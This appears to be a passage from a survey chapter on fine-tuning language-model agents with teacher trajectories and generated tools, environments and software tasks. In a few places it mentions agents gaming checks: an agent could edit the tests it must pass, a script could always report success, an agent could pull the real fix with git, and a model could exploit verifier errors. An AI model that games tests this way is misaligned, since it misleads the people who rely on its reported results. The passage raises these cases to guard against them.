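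Chen and colleagues also tried adding trajectories from two other prompting methods. One set contained 187 single-round trajectories, converted from answers that GPT-4 had reasoned out without searching. The other contained 47 long trajectories in which GPT-4 had paused to reflect on its progress. For GPT-3.5, adding the answers without searches raised the HotpotQA score from 39.4% to 41.0%, adding the reflective trajectories lowered it to 38.8%, and adding both gave 40.0%. All these differences are within the margin of error. Among the open models, the paper reports that adding answers without searches helped Llama 2 and hurt CodeLlama. The full mixture gave the worst results for the two smaller CodeLlama models and the best for the largest.

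Mixing methods had a clearer benefit when the training data covered several kinds of question. GPT-3.5 trained on search trajectories from three datasets scored 55.5% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, below the 61.0% it reached with prompting alone. Adding examples answered without searching to the training data raised the score to 72.9%. A model trained only on search trajectories may learn to search even when reasoning alone would work better.

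The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also lost less accuracy when the search tool was faulty. When the tool returned "None" half of the time, the prompted model's score on HotpotQA fell from 31.4% to 20.8%, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 39.2% to 33.6%. When half of the results were random text from other searches, the prompted model scored 22.6% and the fine-tuned model 37.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest the reason is that GPT-4's trajectories already contained poor search results and sensible responses to them. Some of the robustness could also come from answering from memory, since GPT-3.5 got 22.4% right without search. They report these tests only for GPT-3.5, so it is unclear whether the small open models gained the same robustness.

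FireAct also tests loss masking directly, by training a 7B and a 13B model on four data mixtures with and without a mask over the tool results. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these were Llama 2 or CodeLlama models.) For the 7B model, the mask changed the score by less than two points on every mixture. For the 13B model, it made almost no difference on two mixtures and lowered the score by 5.4 and 3.8 points on the other two. These results do not show that masking improves accuracy, at least when tool results are short search snippets, although the usual argument for it is sound.

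Skills learned on HotpotQA carried over mainly to similar questions. With worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B scored 35.2% on Bamboogle, another set of questions that combine facts, up from 11.2% before fine-tuning. On StrategyQA, its score fell from 59.0% to 52.0%.

### AgentTuning and the case for mixing in conversation

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) aimed for broader ability by training on six kinds of task: household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), online shopping, web navigation, questions about a knowledge graph, operating-system commands and database queries. Four of the tasks came with training instructions. For the other two, they adapted an existing dataset or had GPT-4 write new instructions. GPT-4 then attempted the tasks in the ReAct format, except for some of the web navigation, which they gave to GPT-3.5 to save money.

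The resulting dataset, AgentInstruct, contains only trajectories that scored high enough on an automatic reward, which measured from 0 to 1 how fully each attempt completed its task. The researchers required a perfect score except in web navigation, where they lowered the threshold to two-thirds because too few attempts were perfect. This left 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 instructions (5.3%), and the yield ranged from 35% for household chores to 0.5% for web navigation. In a comparison on the 7B model, training on filtered trajectories gave an overall score of 1.96 on the six tasks, against 1.34 for unfiltered ones. The scores are weighted so that the average model in the comparison gets 1.

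Household chores make up 18% of the dataset's trajectories but about 46% of its rounds, because they average 13.5 rounds each. An objective that sums over the agent's tokens gives such long tasks more influence. This may help explain why the chores show the largest gain, with the 7B model rising from 2% to 84%.

The researchers mixed AgentInstruct with ordinary conversations between users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. With η as the share of agent data, the loss is

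L = −η E_agent[log π(y | x)] − (1 − η) E_general[log π(y | x)]

where x is the instruction and history, y is the model's response, and each E is an average over one of the two datasets. They settled on η = 0.2, which means 80% general conversation. The table shows why they needed it, with overall scores on the six training tasks ("seen") and on six others, including science experiments, a card game and web browsing ("unseen").

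| Training data | 7B seen | 7B unseen | 13B seen | 13B unseen | 70B seen | 70B unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 chat) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Agent data only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.10 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| 20% agent data | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 0.78 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

On this scale, GPT-3.5 scored 1.59 on the seen tasks and 1.49 on the unseen ones. Training on agent data alone made the two smaller models almost useless on unseen tasks. It also weakened their general skills, such as mathematics and coding, while the mixture largely preserved them. Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents rely on general abilities, which are weakened by training on agent data alone.

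At 7B and 13B, however, conversations alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement on unseen tasks. The agent trajectories added much only at 70B, where they raised the score from 0.98 to 1.40. The claim that trajectory training produced a general agent therefore depends mainly on the largest model. The researchers chose the 20% share because it worked best on the unseen tasks, so these tasks were not a fully independent test of the training recipe.

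A later evaluation in the ATLAS work described below tested the 7B model on 14 tasks, 12 of which were not in AgentInstruct. The model averaged about 7% on those 12, compared with 2.7% for the original Llama 2.

Much of the gain on tasks seen in training came from eliminating elementary errors. The original Llama 2 models often repeated an action or wrote an invalid one. In one example, the original 70B model responded to an error message by telling the user to implement the function, while the trained model corrected the call. Zeng and colleagues infer that the original model already had much of the necessary ability and needed training to apply it.

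### Agent-FLAN and the separation of format from reasoning

A student can appear to learn a trajectory well by learning its format. Labels such as "Thought" and "Action" and the punctuation of JSON recur in every round, so the student quickly learns to predict them. *Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss on format and content separately while training on ReAct data. The format loss dropped to 0.04 when the content loss was still 0.54, a gap that an average over all tokens would have hidden.

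To fix this, they rewrote the trajectories as ordinary conversation. The agent's thought becomes a plain remark, followed by inserted prompts for the tool's name and arguments. They masked these prompts out of the loss. They also kept 10% of the data in ReAct format and added 2,000 examples of following format instructions, so that the model could still produce a required format.

The rewriting also let them weight skills separately. They divided the data into reasoning, choosing a function ("retrieval"), filling in its arguments ("understanding") and following the format, then halved one part at a time. On T-Eval, a test of individual tool-use skills, halving the reasoning data lowered the score by 1.1 points and halving the understanding data lowered it by 0.3. Halving either of the other two parts improved the score slightly. They chose weights of 1 for reasoning, 0.25 for retrieval and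 0.75 for understanding. The weighted data raised the T-Eval score from 61.8 to 66.3 and used 18.1 million tokens, compared with 19.2 million for the ReAct version.

Agent-FLAN also addresses invented tool calls and other unrequested tool use. Existing training data mostly contained conversations without tools and tasks with suitable tools, so the model had not seen requests that needed a missing tool, or ordinary questions asked while tools were available. Chen and colleagues took 761 requests from an existing tool-use dataset, had GPT-3.5 reply to them without tools, and attached irrelevant tools to half of the examples. In these negative examples, the correct response is plain text, often an admission that the assistant cannot look something up.

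The Agent-H benchmark was built from 1,845 samples of function-calling conversations to test whether negative training examples reduce invented tool calls. When a plain reply was correct, the model trained without negative examples wrongly used ReAct labels 15.6% of the time and phrases such as "I will use" 13.5% of the time. Negative examples reduced these rates to 9.9% and 11.9%, while the T-Eval score fell by only 0.3 points. The benchmark looks for telltale phrases, so it measures invented calls only indirectly.

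The table compares 7B models on the paper's main tests. The AgentTuning row shows results for a new version that the researchers trained on the same amount of data as Agent-FLAN.

| Model | HotpotQA | Science tasks | WebArena | T-Eval | Agent-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22.6 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 27.4 | 78.7 |
| FireAct | 26.2 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 40.4 |
| AgentTuning | 25.4 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 61.8 | 84.5 |
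| Agent-FLAN | 28.5 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 66.0 | 89.1 |

FireAct, trained on one format and one tool, did much worse than the original Llama 2 on T-Eval and Agent-H. Agent-FLAN averaged 41.7 across the five tests, against 38.2 for AgentTuning. This lead somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers took their division of skills from T-Eval and compared data mixtures on T-Eval and HotpotQA. The gains of 3.2 points on science tasks and 2.0 on WebArena, a web-browsing test, are better evidence that the method transfers.

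### Why imitation gets harder on long tasks

A teacher's trajectories cover only the states that the teacher reached. Once the student makes a mistake of its own, it may face a situation that no recording contains, and its next action is then more likely to be wrong too. Suppose that a student errs on 1% of steps when the history looks like the teacher's. If it always gets back on track at once, it makes 0.2 errors on average in a 20-step task and 0.4 in a 40-step task. In the worst case, every step from the first mistake onwards is wrong, and the expected number of wrong steps in a task of T steps is

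Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ), for t from 1 to T

which is about 2.0 for 20 steps and 7.2 for 40. As long as errors are rare, this total grows roughly with the square of the task's length. Real agents fall somewhere between the two cases. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with planted mistakes showed a similar effect in models that did not reason before answering. Filtering can make the problem worse, because discarding failed attempts also discards many of the states that a weaker student will get into.

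Fine-tuning on recorded trajectories also teaches the model to copy unnecessary steps, because the standard objective gives a pointless search the same weight per token as the search that found the answer. A filter that checks only the final outcome will keep a trajectory with ten unnecessary tool calls if the last answer is correct.

Long trajectories may also lose their endings, because training software commonly cuts off whatever exceeds the maximum sequence length, which was 4,096 tokens for Zeng and colleagues. The missing part is where the teacher checks its results, gives the answer and stops. A student trained on many truncated trajectories therefore gets much less practice at finishing tasks than at starting them. Leaving out overlong trajectories avoids this but removes the longest tasks from the data. The size of truncation's effect is unclear.

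### Training on selected steps

One remedy is to keep the whole trajectory in the input but compute the loss only on the steps that matter most. *ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to select up to 30% of the steps in each trajectory, choosing those where the agent made a plan, recognized key information, took a decisive action or corrected an earlier mistake. The sum over t in the masked objective then covers only these steps.

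The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on trajectories from ten kinds of task, including household chores, shopping, word games and weather queries. They tested it on new examples of those tasks and on four unseen tasks. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Steps that count towards the loss | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| All steps | 60.5 | 36.2 |
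| 30% selected by GPT-4o | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| 30% selected at random | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30% that GPT-4o did not select | 56.2 | 29.9 |
| 30% that the model found hardest to predict | 53.2 | 22.1 |

On seen tasks, GPT-4o's selection of steps beat both the full trajectories and the random selection by more than five points. On unseen tasks, it beat the random selection by only 0.3 points. Two of the four unseen tasks have just 20 test cases each, so one more success on either would raise the average by 1.25 points. A random 40% of steps scored 32.7 on the unseen tasks, well below the random 30%, which suggests that chance plays a large role. The results support the claim that careful selection helps on familiar tasks, but provide little evidence on whether it helps an agent generalize.

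Chen and colleagues argue that training on the hardest steps gives poor results because it makes the student copy the teacher's style. A step can be hard to predict because it matters or simply because the teacher phrased it oddly. Results also depend on which model selects the steps. On BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simple grid world, the student scored 78.9 when GPT-4o selected the steps and 67.2 when the open-weight Llama-3.1-70B did.

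Another test started the original model just after each critical step, with the teacher's earlier actions already done. The model's success rate rose from 54.8% to 76.4% on BabyAI and from 18% to 44% in a maze. The researchers conclude that the model could already handle most of the remaining steps. But starting partway also leaves less of the task to complete, so starting anywhere along a successful route would probably have produced part of the gain.

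### Editing the trajectory itself

ATLAS leaves wasted steps in the history, so the student still reads them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove them in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*. GPT-5.4 first draws a graph of each trajectory, with an arrow from one round to a later one if the later round uses a specific fact found in the earlier one. Software then deletes any round with no outgoing arrow, except the question and the final answer, and repeats this until no such round remains.

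In one of the paper's examples, a user asks who founded SAGE Publishing and who set up its first international office in London. The agent's first search finds the founder. Its second search, for the London office, returns the same page. The agent then opens the company's history and finds that the office dates from 1971. The final answer uses the first and third calls, so the software deletes the second.

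Another edit merges two rounds if they depend on the same earlier rounds and the same later round uses their results. In this example, the first search and the visit to the history page become a single round with two calls. A language model can then rewrite the combined thoughts as one coherent passage.

The researchers applied these edits to 6,196 trajectories and used them to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight model that handles images and text. They tested the results on four sets of visual questions that require search tools.

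| Training data | Accuracy | Messages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 41.7 | 8,977 |
| Unedited trajectories | 48.4% | 23.9 | 20,940 |
| Rounds deleted by a language model | 44.3% | 27.3 | 19,540 |
| Dead ends pruned | 50.0% | 15.9 | 14,657 |
| Pruned, merged and rephrased | 48.1% | 14.3 | 10,977 |

The original model's low token count is misleading because on the hardest question set, the model often got stuck repeating short messages until it reached the 128-round limit.

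Pruning the training data reduced the agent's token use by 30%, and merging with rephrasing reduced it by 48%, with little change in accuracy. This is good evidence that student models copy their teacher's waste. The 1.7-point accuracy gain from pruning is less certain, because the reported score is the best of four saved versions evaluated on the test questions, while only one version of the model trained on unedited data was evaluated. The other three versions trained on pruned data scored between 45.1% and 47.9%, all below the unedited baseline.

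Simply asking a language model to delete unnecessary rounds from the trajectories removed all the benefit of training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to later rounds that still cited facts from the deleted ones. A student trained on such data learns to state facts that appear nowhere in its input. When the software merged rounds that fed different later steps, the trained agent hit the 128-round limit two to three times as often as with a stricter merge. The merged examples contained several calls in one message, but the scaffold usually handled one at a time.

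Pruning may also do harm that these tests would not detect. A dead end followed by a better search is an example of recovery, and deleting the dead end leaves only the better search. In the SAGE example, the pruned trajectory still includes the agent's remark that the previous result added nothing new, although that result is gone. ATLAS can preserve such examples by leaving the failed step in the input and training only on the correction. With either method, the mistakes in the data are the teacher's, so the student has to act in the environment during training to learn from its own.

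## Generating tools, tasks and trajectories at scale

To record a teacher model at work, researchers need tools for it to call and tasks for it to attempt. The public web has plenty of manuals and API documentation, but few step-by-step records that show each call, what it returned and what the user did next. In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons why no varied collection of such records existed. Nobody had assembled a broad set of APIs that suited language models, and writing realistic examples by hand is laborious because many of them involve several exchanges between a user, a model and a tool.

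Researchers therefore generate the data, using language models for most steps. Their methods differ mainly in how real the tools are. The simplest have a language model make up each tool's replies, while the most realistic have an agent edit existing software and run its tests.

### Tools that a language model plays

Tang and colleagues started from public-apis, an online list of more than 1,400 web services. They used only each service's name and short introduction, so it did not matter whether the service still worked. ChatGPT wrote a description, a set of functions with inputs and outputs, and a machine-readable specification for each of 500 randomly chosen services.

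Three language models then generated each example. One took the role of the user and wrote ten requests per tool. Another took the role of the assistant and selected the calls. The third simulated the tool's replies, using the assistant's call and the tool's specification. The researchers removed examples that had more than five steps, lacked a relevant call or contained output that software could not parse. This left 3,938 examples for 426 tools. The examples average 1.66 steps, and 64% contain a single call.

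A human annotator reviewed 100 of the examples and judged 88% of the requests solvable and 92% of the tool replies effective. The assistant's actions and final answer were accurate in only 80% of the examples, so roughly one in five trained the student on a mistake.

Training on this data still helped a great deal. Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, handled 16% of requests correctly on simulated tools that were not in the training data, as judged by GPT-4. Fine-tuning raised this to 70%. On requests for 11 real APIs, the score rose from 12.3% to 61.4%. GPT-3.5 scored 75% on the simulated tools and 72.8% on the real ones, a smaller drop than the fine-tuned model's. This may mean invented replies are easier to handle than real ones, but the two test sets contain only 100 and 114 requests and cover different tools.

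*ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the collection to 26,507 APIs in 390 domains, some real and the rest synthetic. A language model first extracted functions from technical manuals, product specifications and similar documents in pre-training data and arranged them in a tree. The model then created each new API from a few branches of the tree, with an existing API as an example, and varied the result by adding parameters, tightening constraints or changing data types.

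ToolACE also adjusts the difficulty of the examples to the student. The measure is the student's average loss on the correct response before training:

H = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the request, t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the response, and p is the probability that the student assigns to each token. Examples that the student already gets right set the lower limit of useful loss, and examples whose loss stays high even after a trial fine-tune set the upper limit. When a new example falls outside this range, the model that plays the user has to write a harder or easier request. A harder request might need more APIs or be worded less like the API's description. The benefit seems small. Liu and colleagues trained the same model separately on the 60,000 easiest, middle and hardest examples, and the middle set did only slightly better.

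ToolACE checks its generated tool calls without running them. Rules check that the function exists, that the required arguments are present and that their format matches the documentation. Language models then check whether the argument values come from the conversation, whether the responses complete the task, and whether each invented tool reply fits the API's definition. Models trained on data that passed both layers did better than models trained on the larger set that passed only the rules.

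A simulated tool's reply can fit the tool's definition and still contradict an earlier reply. Suppose the bicycle shop from the first section has no database and a language model simulates all its tools. The customer cancels her lamp, and the model returns a confirmation. Three calls later, the agent looks up the order again, and the model's reply lists the lamp as shipped under a new number. Each reply is plausible in isolation, but no stored record connects them. The model can keep its replies consistent only by rereading the conversation, which gets harder as the trajectory grows and more calls make changes. Data made this way is therefore safest for short tasks that only look things up.

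Liu and colleagues used their data to train a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trained model ranked third overall on version 3 of BFCL with 59.2%, within half a point of two GPT-4 models. It scored 89.3% on basic single calls but only 14.4% on multi-turn conversations, where GPT-4o mini scored 25.8%. Those conversations use services that store state, so the low score is consistent with the concern about contradictory replies, but the trained model's size or a shortage of long conversations in the data could also explain it.

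### Live services and tree search

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 53,190 real web APIs for *ToolLLM* from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer APIs. They found many broken or unreliable and kept 16,464.

The researchers gave ChatGPT the documentation for a few APIs at a time and had it write requests that would need them. Tools picked at random rarely belong in the same request, so for requests involving several tools, the researchers drew two to five from the same category or themed collection. The process produced nearly 200,000 requests.

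Solving the requests was harder, because an agent in the ReAct format follows a single path and one bad call can trap it in a loop. Qin and colleagues instead had ChatGPT search a tree of possible paths. At each node, the model writes a thought and a call, and the real service returns a result. The model can also give a final answer or give up on the current branch. If it gives up, the search returns to an earlier node, where the model is shown what it has already tried and is prompted for something different.

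Suppose a user asks for the weather at a particular stadium. On the first branch, the agent might send the stadium's name to a weather service that accepts only coordinates, get an error, try another spelling and give up. It would then return to the earlier node, look up the coordinates and send those to the weather service. The search is depth-first, following one branch to its end before opening another. Exploring many branches side by side would waste calls, because one working path is enough.

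The table shows the percentage of requests that ChatGPT completed with each method. Another ChatGPT-based program judged whether each request was completed, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 87.1% of the time.

| Method | One tool | Tools from one category | Tools from one collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| ReAct, repeated up to the cost of tree search | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
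| Tree search | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

The middle row shows that tree search has benefits beyond allowing extra attempts. It helps most on requests that involve several tools, where restarting repeats all the steps that had already worked.

The final dataset has 126,486 solved requests, and building it took 469,585 real API calls. Qin and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, producing ToolLLaMA. With tree search at test time, ToolLLaMA completed 66.7% of test requests, slightly more than its teacher, ChatGPT, at 64.8%. With a single ReAct attempt, ToolLLaMA completed 29.0%, behind ChatGPT at 40.2%, so much of its higher score came from the search.

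Live services' responses change over time, so Qin and colleagues could not write down a fixed correct answer for each request, and nobody can exactly repeat the recordings later. Tree search on live services is also suited mainly to tools that read data, because going back to an earlier node does not undo an action such as booking a hotel room.

### Three checks on a function call

APIGen, which Salesforce researchers published in 2024, uses functions that its software can run during data generation. Liu and colleagues list it with 3,673 APIs in 21 domains in their comparison of datasets. A language model receives some of these functions and writes a request together with the calls that should answer it. APIGen then checks each example's format, execution and meaning.

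Suppose the request is "How much is 250 Swiss francs in yen?" and the function is `convert(amount, source, target)`, which takes three-letter currency codes. The table shows what happens to four invented answers as they go through the checks.

| Proposed call | Format | Execution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `convert(amount=250, from="CHF", to="JPY")` | Fails: the arguments `from` and `to` do not exist | Not reached | Not reached |
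| `convert(amount=250, source="CHF", target="YEN")` | Passes | Fails: unknown currency | Not reached |
| `convert(amount=250, source="JPY", target="CHF")` | Passes | Passes | Fails: converts yen to francs |
| `convert(amount=250, source="CHF", target="JPY")` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The first check only parses text, so it removes the most easily detected mistakes before any calls are run. The second runs the calls and catches errors that parsing misses. For instance, ToolACE's rules might have accepted "YEN", which has the right format for a currency code but isn't a valid one. The third uses a language model to compare the request with the call and its result. This makes it the least dependable of the three, but without it the dataset would include calls that run without errors and still don't answer the request.

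Training on accurate single requests does not prepare a model for multi-turn conversations. Liu and colleagues reported that xLAM-7b-fc-r, a 7B model from the APIGen project, scored 86.8% on BFCL's basic single calls and 0% on its multi-turn conversations.

### Simulated users and justified decisions

A 2025 successor, APIGen-MT, adds the conversations its predecessor lacked, working in two stages. First, a language model drafts a blueprint with the user's goal, the tool calls that would achieve it and the expected outcome. Software runs the calls to confirm that they work, and other language models review the task. In the second stage, one model plays the user, revealing the goal bit by bit, and a teacher model plays the agent.

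In the bicycle shop, the blueprint might be to change the delivery address of customer 4471's helmet order. The simulated user would open with "I've moved house", then identify the order and give the new address only when the agent asked. The pipeline keeps the conversation if the agent leaves the database in the state the blueprint requires. The blueprint specifies the correct outcome before the conversation starts, so no judge has to work it out afterwards.

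Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trajectory2Gym* that success is too weak a test for training data, because a successful conversation may include actions that nothing in it justified. In their example, a customer asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp, then confirms only the lamp. The shop's software would accept an exchange of both items, so a filter that checks only whether calls run would keep the wrong action. The software that collects the data may also give the teacher model information that the student model will never see, such as an order number. A student trained to copy that number learns to write order numbers it has no way of knowing.

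Their remedy extends loss masking. The mask in the previous section asked only who wrote a token. Hu and colleagues also ask whether the agent had grounds for the decision at the time. For decision t, the mask is

mₜ = R × Q × eₜ × vₜ

where every factor is 0 or 1. R records whether the whole task succeeded, and Q whether the required operations happened in the right order. For a tool call, eₜ is 1 if the call ran without an error, and vₜ is 1 if the tool was available to the agent and any identifiers in the arguments had already appeared where the agent could see them. A failed call gets no weight in training but stays in the input together with its error message, so that the student can learn from the correction that follows.

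Generated trajectories also tend to be easy. Hu and colleagues started with 34,772 candidates that had passed their checks. In 40.9% of them, at most two decisions counted towards the loss, and only 10.0% included a usable decision after a genuine error. Drawing more examples at random would mostly add similar ones, so they looked for rare sequences, such as a failed lookup, a question to the customer, a second lookup and a cancellation. They then generated a request and a starting state that would lead to each sequence. They also gave each trajectory the same total weight in the loss, which prevents the imbalance that household chores caused in AgentTuning.

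Training on between 11,600 and 19,900 of these trajectories raised the τ²-bench score of Qwen3-4B from 19.2% to 69.2% and that of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 28.3% to 84.2%. The gains come from the whole recipe, including the new tasks, the mask and the weighting. They are much too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences of a few points could be, because each model attempted each task once and, judging by the scores, each domain had only 20 to 40 test tasks.

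### Environments written as programs

A pipeline that generates conversations still needs a setting for them, such as a shop or an airline, with working tools and a database. Building these settings by hand limits the variety of the data. Two projects from early 2026, EnvScaler and Agent World Model, generate the environment as well. A language model writes the tools as a program instead of simulating their responses, and the program stores the environment's state. If an agent cancels an order, every later lookup shows it as cancelled, however long the trajectory is.

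Such an environment has five parts, which the bicycle shop can illustrate. The first is the schema, which defines the kinds of data the shop holds. The shop's schema has tables for customers, orders and shipments, and an order can be pending, shipped or cancelled.

The second part is the set of tools, ordinary functions that read or change those tables and enforce the shop's rules. For example, `cancel_order` returns an error if the order has already shipped.

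The next step is to create a task, such as "Please cancel anything of mine that hasn't been sent yet." The starting state has to make this task possible and somewhat difficult. For example, customer 4471 might have a shipped lamp and a pending helmet, while the database also holds other customers' pending orders. An agent that cancels every pending order would fail.

The last part is the verifier, which compares the database before and after the agent's work:

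```python
def verify(before, after):
    expected = copy.deepcopy(before)
    expected["orders"]["5530"]["status"] = "cancelled"   # the helmet
    return after == expected
```

This verifier accepts any sequence of calls that reaches the right result, but it rejects an agent that cancels the helmet and also changes any other record.

Software can test a task's starting state, reference solution and verifier against each other before training starts. The verifier should reject the untouched starting state and accept the state that the reference solution produces. The first check rules out the flaw that let an agent pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks with empty responses. A program can also restore the starting state exactly, so many agents can attempt the same task under the same conditions. Exact resets matter even more for reinforcement learning than for recording a teacher's trajectories.

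A consistent environment can still be unrealistic. A generated shop has only the complications that the model wrote into it, so it may lack the duplicate accounts, half-completed refunds and system timeouts that occur in real shops. If the same model writes the task and its verifier, it can also make the same mistake in both, which the tests above will not detect.

### Software projects, from invented to real

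Software projects usually come with tests that can be used to check an agent's work. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes SWE-Playground, a system that instead generates projects, tasks and tests from scratch. A language model proposes a project and divides it into tasks, each about as large as a typical code contribution. Agents then set up the files, write strict tests and implement the functions. The implementing agent can read the tests and could edit them to make its code pass, so the system restores the original tests before grading.

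SWE-smith, from 2025, creates artificial bugs in real projects. It starts with a project whose tests pass and breaks something, for example by having a language model rewrite a function or by combining several smaller bugs. In the bicycle shop's code, a rewritten function might count the days until delivery from tomorrow instead of today. If an existing test then fails, the bug becomes a task, with the original code as a known solution. Researchers install each project once and can then create many bugs in it. However, these bugs may be simpler than real ones, which can come from a misunderstanding that affects several files.

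A 32B model trained on SWE-smith data solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig compared 7B models and found that the choice of training tasks affects which other skills a model learns. Their SWE-Playground model, trained on 704 trajectories, scored 17.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 15.2% for a SWE-smith model trained on about 2,000. On SWT-Bench, where an agent has to write a test that reproduces a reported bug, the SWE-Playground model scored 4.5% and the SWE-smith model scored zero. SWE-Playground's data includes tasks of this kind, so the SWT-Bench result is mainly evidence that practice in fixing bugs does not automatically teach a model to write tests.

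OpenSWE, described in *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is the largest effort with real bugs whose environments and construction software are both public. The researchers built it from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, often linked to the problem report (the "issue") that prompted them. They kept Python projects with at least five GitHub stars, and required each pull request to have an issue with a description and to change code outside the tests. Their system processed about 572,000 pull requests.

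Turning a pull request into an environment means recreating the project as it was before the change, with the right versions of everything it depends on. Agents running DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, did this work:

1. One agent read the project's documentation and configuration files to find out how to install and test it.
2. A second wrote the instructions for a container, an isolated copy of the software and its dependencies.
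3. A third selected the relevant tests, wrote new ones where necessary and put them in a script.
4. Software ran the script twice. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass once the real fix was in place.
5. A fourth agent read the results, looked for cheats such as a script that always reported success, and sent any errors back for another attempt.

After about two weeks on 64 machines, this produced 45,320 working environments from 12,800 projects, or roughly one for every 13 pull requests.

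Many of these environments were poor training material even though they worked. In one, the issue specified a check of the full commit hash (the long code that identifies a version), but the test required a match on the first seven characters, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. In another, the issue gave the file to edit and the text to change, so the agent had nothing to work out.

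Fu and colleagues removed such cases by difficulty. GLM-4.7, another open-weight model, attempted every task four times, and the researchers kept the successful trajectories only if one or two of the four attempts had succeeded. If the teacher's chance of success on a task is p, the probability that the task survives is

4p(1 − p)³ + 6p²(1 − p)²

This comes to 34% when p is 0.1, 69% when p is 0.4 and only 5% when p is 0.9. The filter removes most tasks that the teacher, GLM-4.7, usually solves and all those it never solves. Because the filter measures difficulty for the teacher, some of the easy tasks it removes might still have taught a weaker student something. The researchers also removed trajectories in which the agent ran `git pull`, which could have downloaded the real fix.

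About 13,000 trajectories remained, from roughly 9,000 environments according to the paper's abstract and about 10,000 according to its conclusion. Fu and colleagues put the cost of building the environments at $891,000 and of sampling and selecting trajectories at another $576,000. Construction cost roughly $20 per environment built, and the total of about $1.47 million comes to about $113 per trajectory kept. Others can download the environments and avoid the construction cost.

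The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on the trajectories and compared them with models trained on SWE-rebench, an earlier collection of real pull requests. They used the same teacher and difficulty filter for both collections. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with the SWE-agent and OpenHands scaffolds.

| Model and scaffold | Trained on SWE-rebench | Trained on OpenSWE | Trained on both |
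|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, SWE-agent | 50.2 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| 32B, OpenHands | 51.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| 72B, SWE-agent | 63.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| 72B, OpenHands | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.5 |

OpenSWE's advantage is large for the 32B model but only 2.6 points for the 72B model. Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the quality and diversity of their environments. OpenSWE also had more than twice as many environments, 45,300 against 18,800, so quantity may explain part of the difference. Its 32B model scored 62.4%, far above the 40.2% for SWE-smith's model of the same size. However, the two projects used different starting models and training data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of using real bugs instead of injected ones.

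### The choice of teacher

In 2023, the teacher was nearly always a closed model. ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 produced ToolAlpaca's data, ChatGPT produced ToolLLM's, and GPT-4 supplied most of the trajectories in FireAct and AgentTuning. Open models were not capable enough to fill this role, and two well-known LLaMA variants, Vicuna and Alpaca, did not complete a single request on ToolLLM's test.

Open-weight models have since become good enough to generate training data for other models. APIGen used DeepSeek and Mixtral models as generators in 2024, and by 2026 OpenSWE used open-weight models both to build its environments and to solve the tasks. Researchers can run these models on their own machines, keep the exact version and record the full reasoning, which closed developers often hide or summarise. Many open-weight licences also permit training on a model's outputs, whereas the terms of the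 main closed services forbid using them to build competing models.

A closed model may still be the strongest teacher available, and its developer has trouble preventing others from using it as one. Anyone with an account can give it tools and tasks, record what it does and train a student on the recordings. Collecting the recordings looks much like ordinary use of an agent. Developers routinely use this practice, called distillation, on their own models, but they object when others do it in bulk without permission.

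OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and had targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding in particular.

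An agent that takes 50 steps needs about 50 exchanges to complete one trajectory. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would make some 320,000 trajectories, about 25 times as many as OpenSWE kept. The 16 million figure is Anthropic's own count, and it does not show how much of the three companies' agentic skill came from copied behaviour and how much from their own environments and reinforcement learning.

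## Reinforcement learning with live tools

A model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) attempts tasks itself, using tools that respond to its actions, so it learns from its own mistakes, unlike a student model trained on recordings. Training needs a verifier that can score thousands of attempts, and the model may learn to exploit any verifier errors.

### From eight attempts to one update

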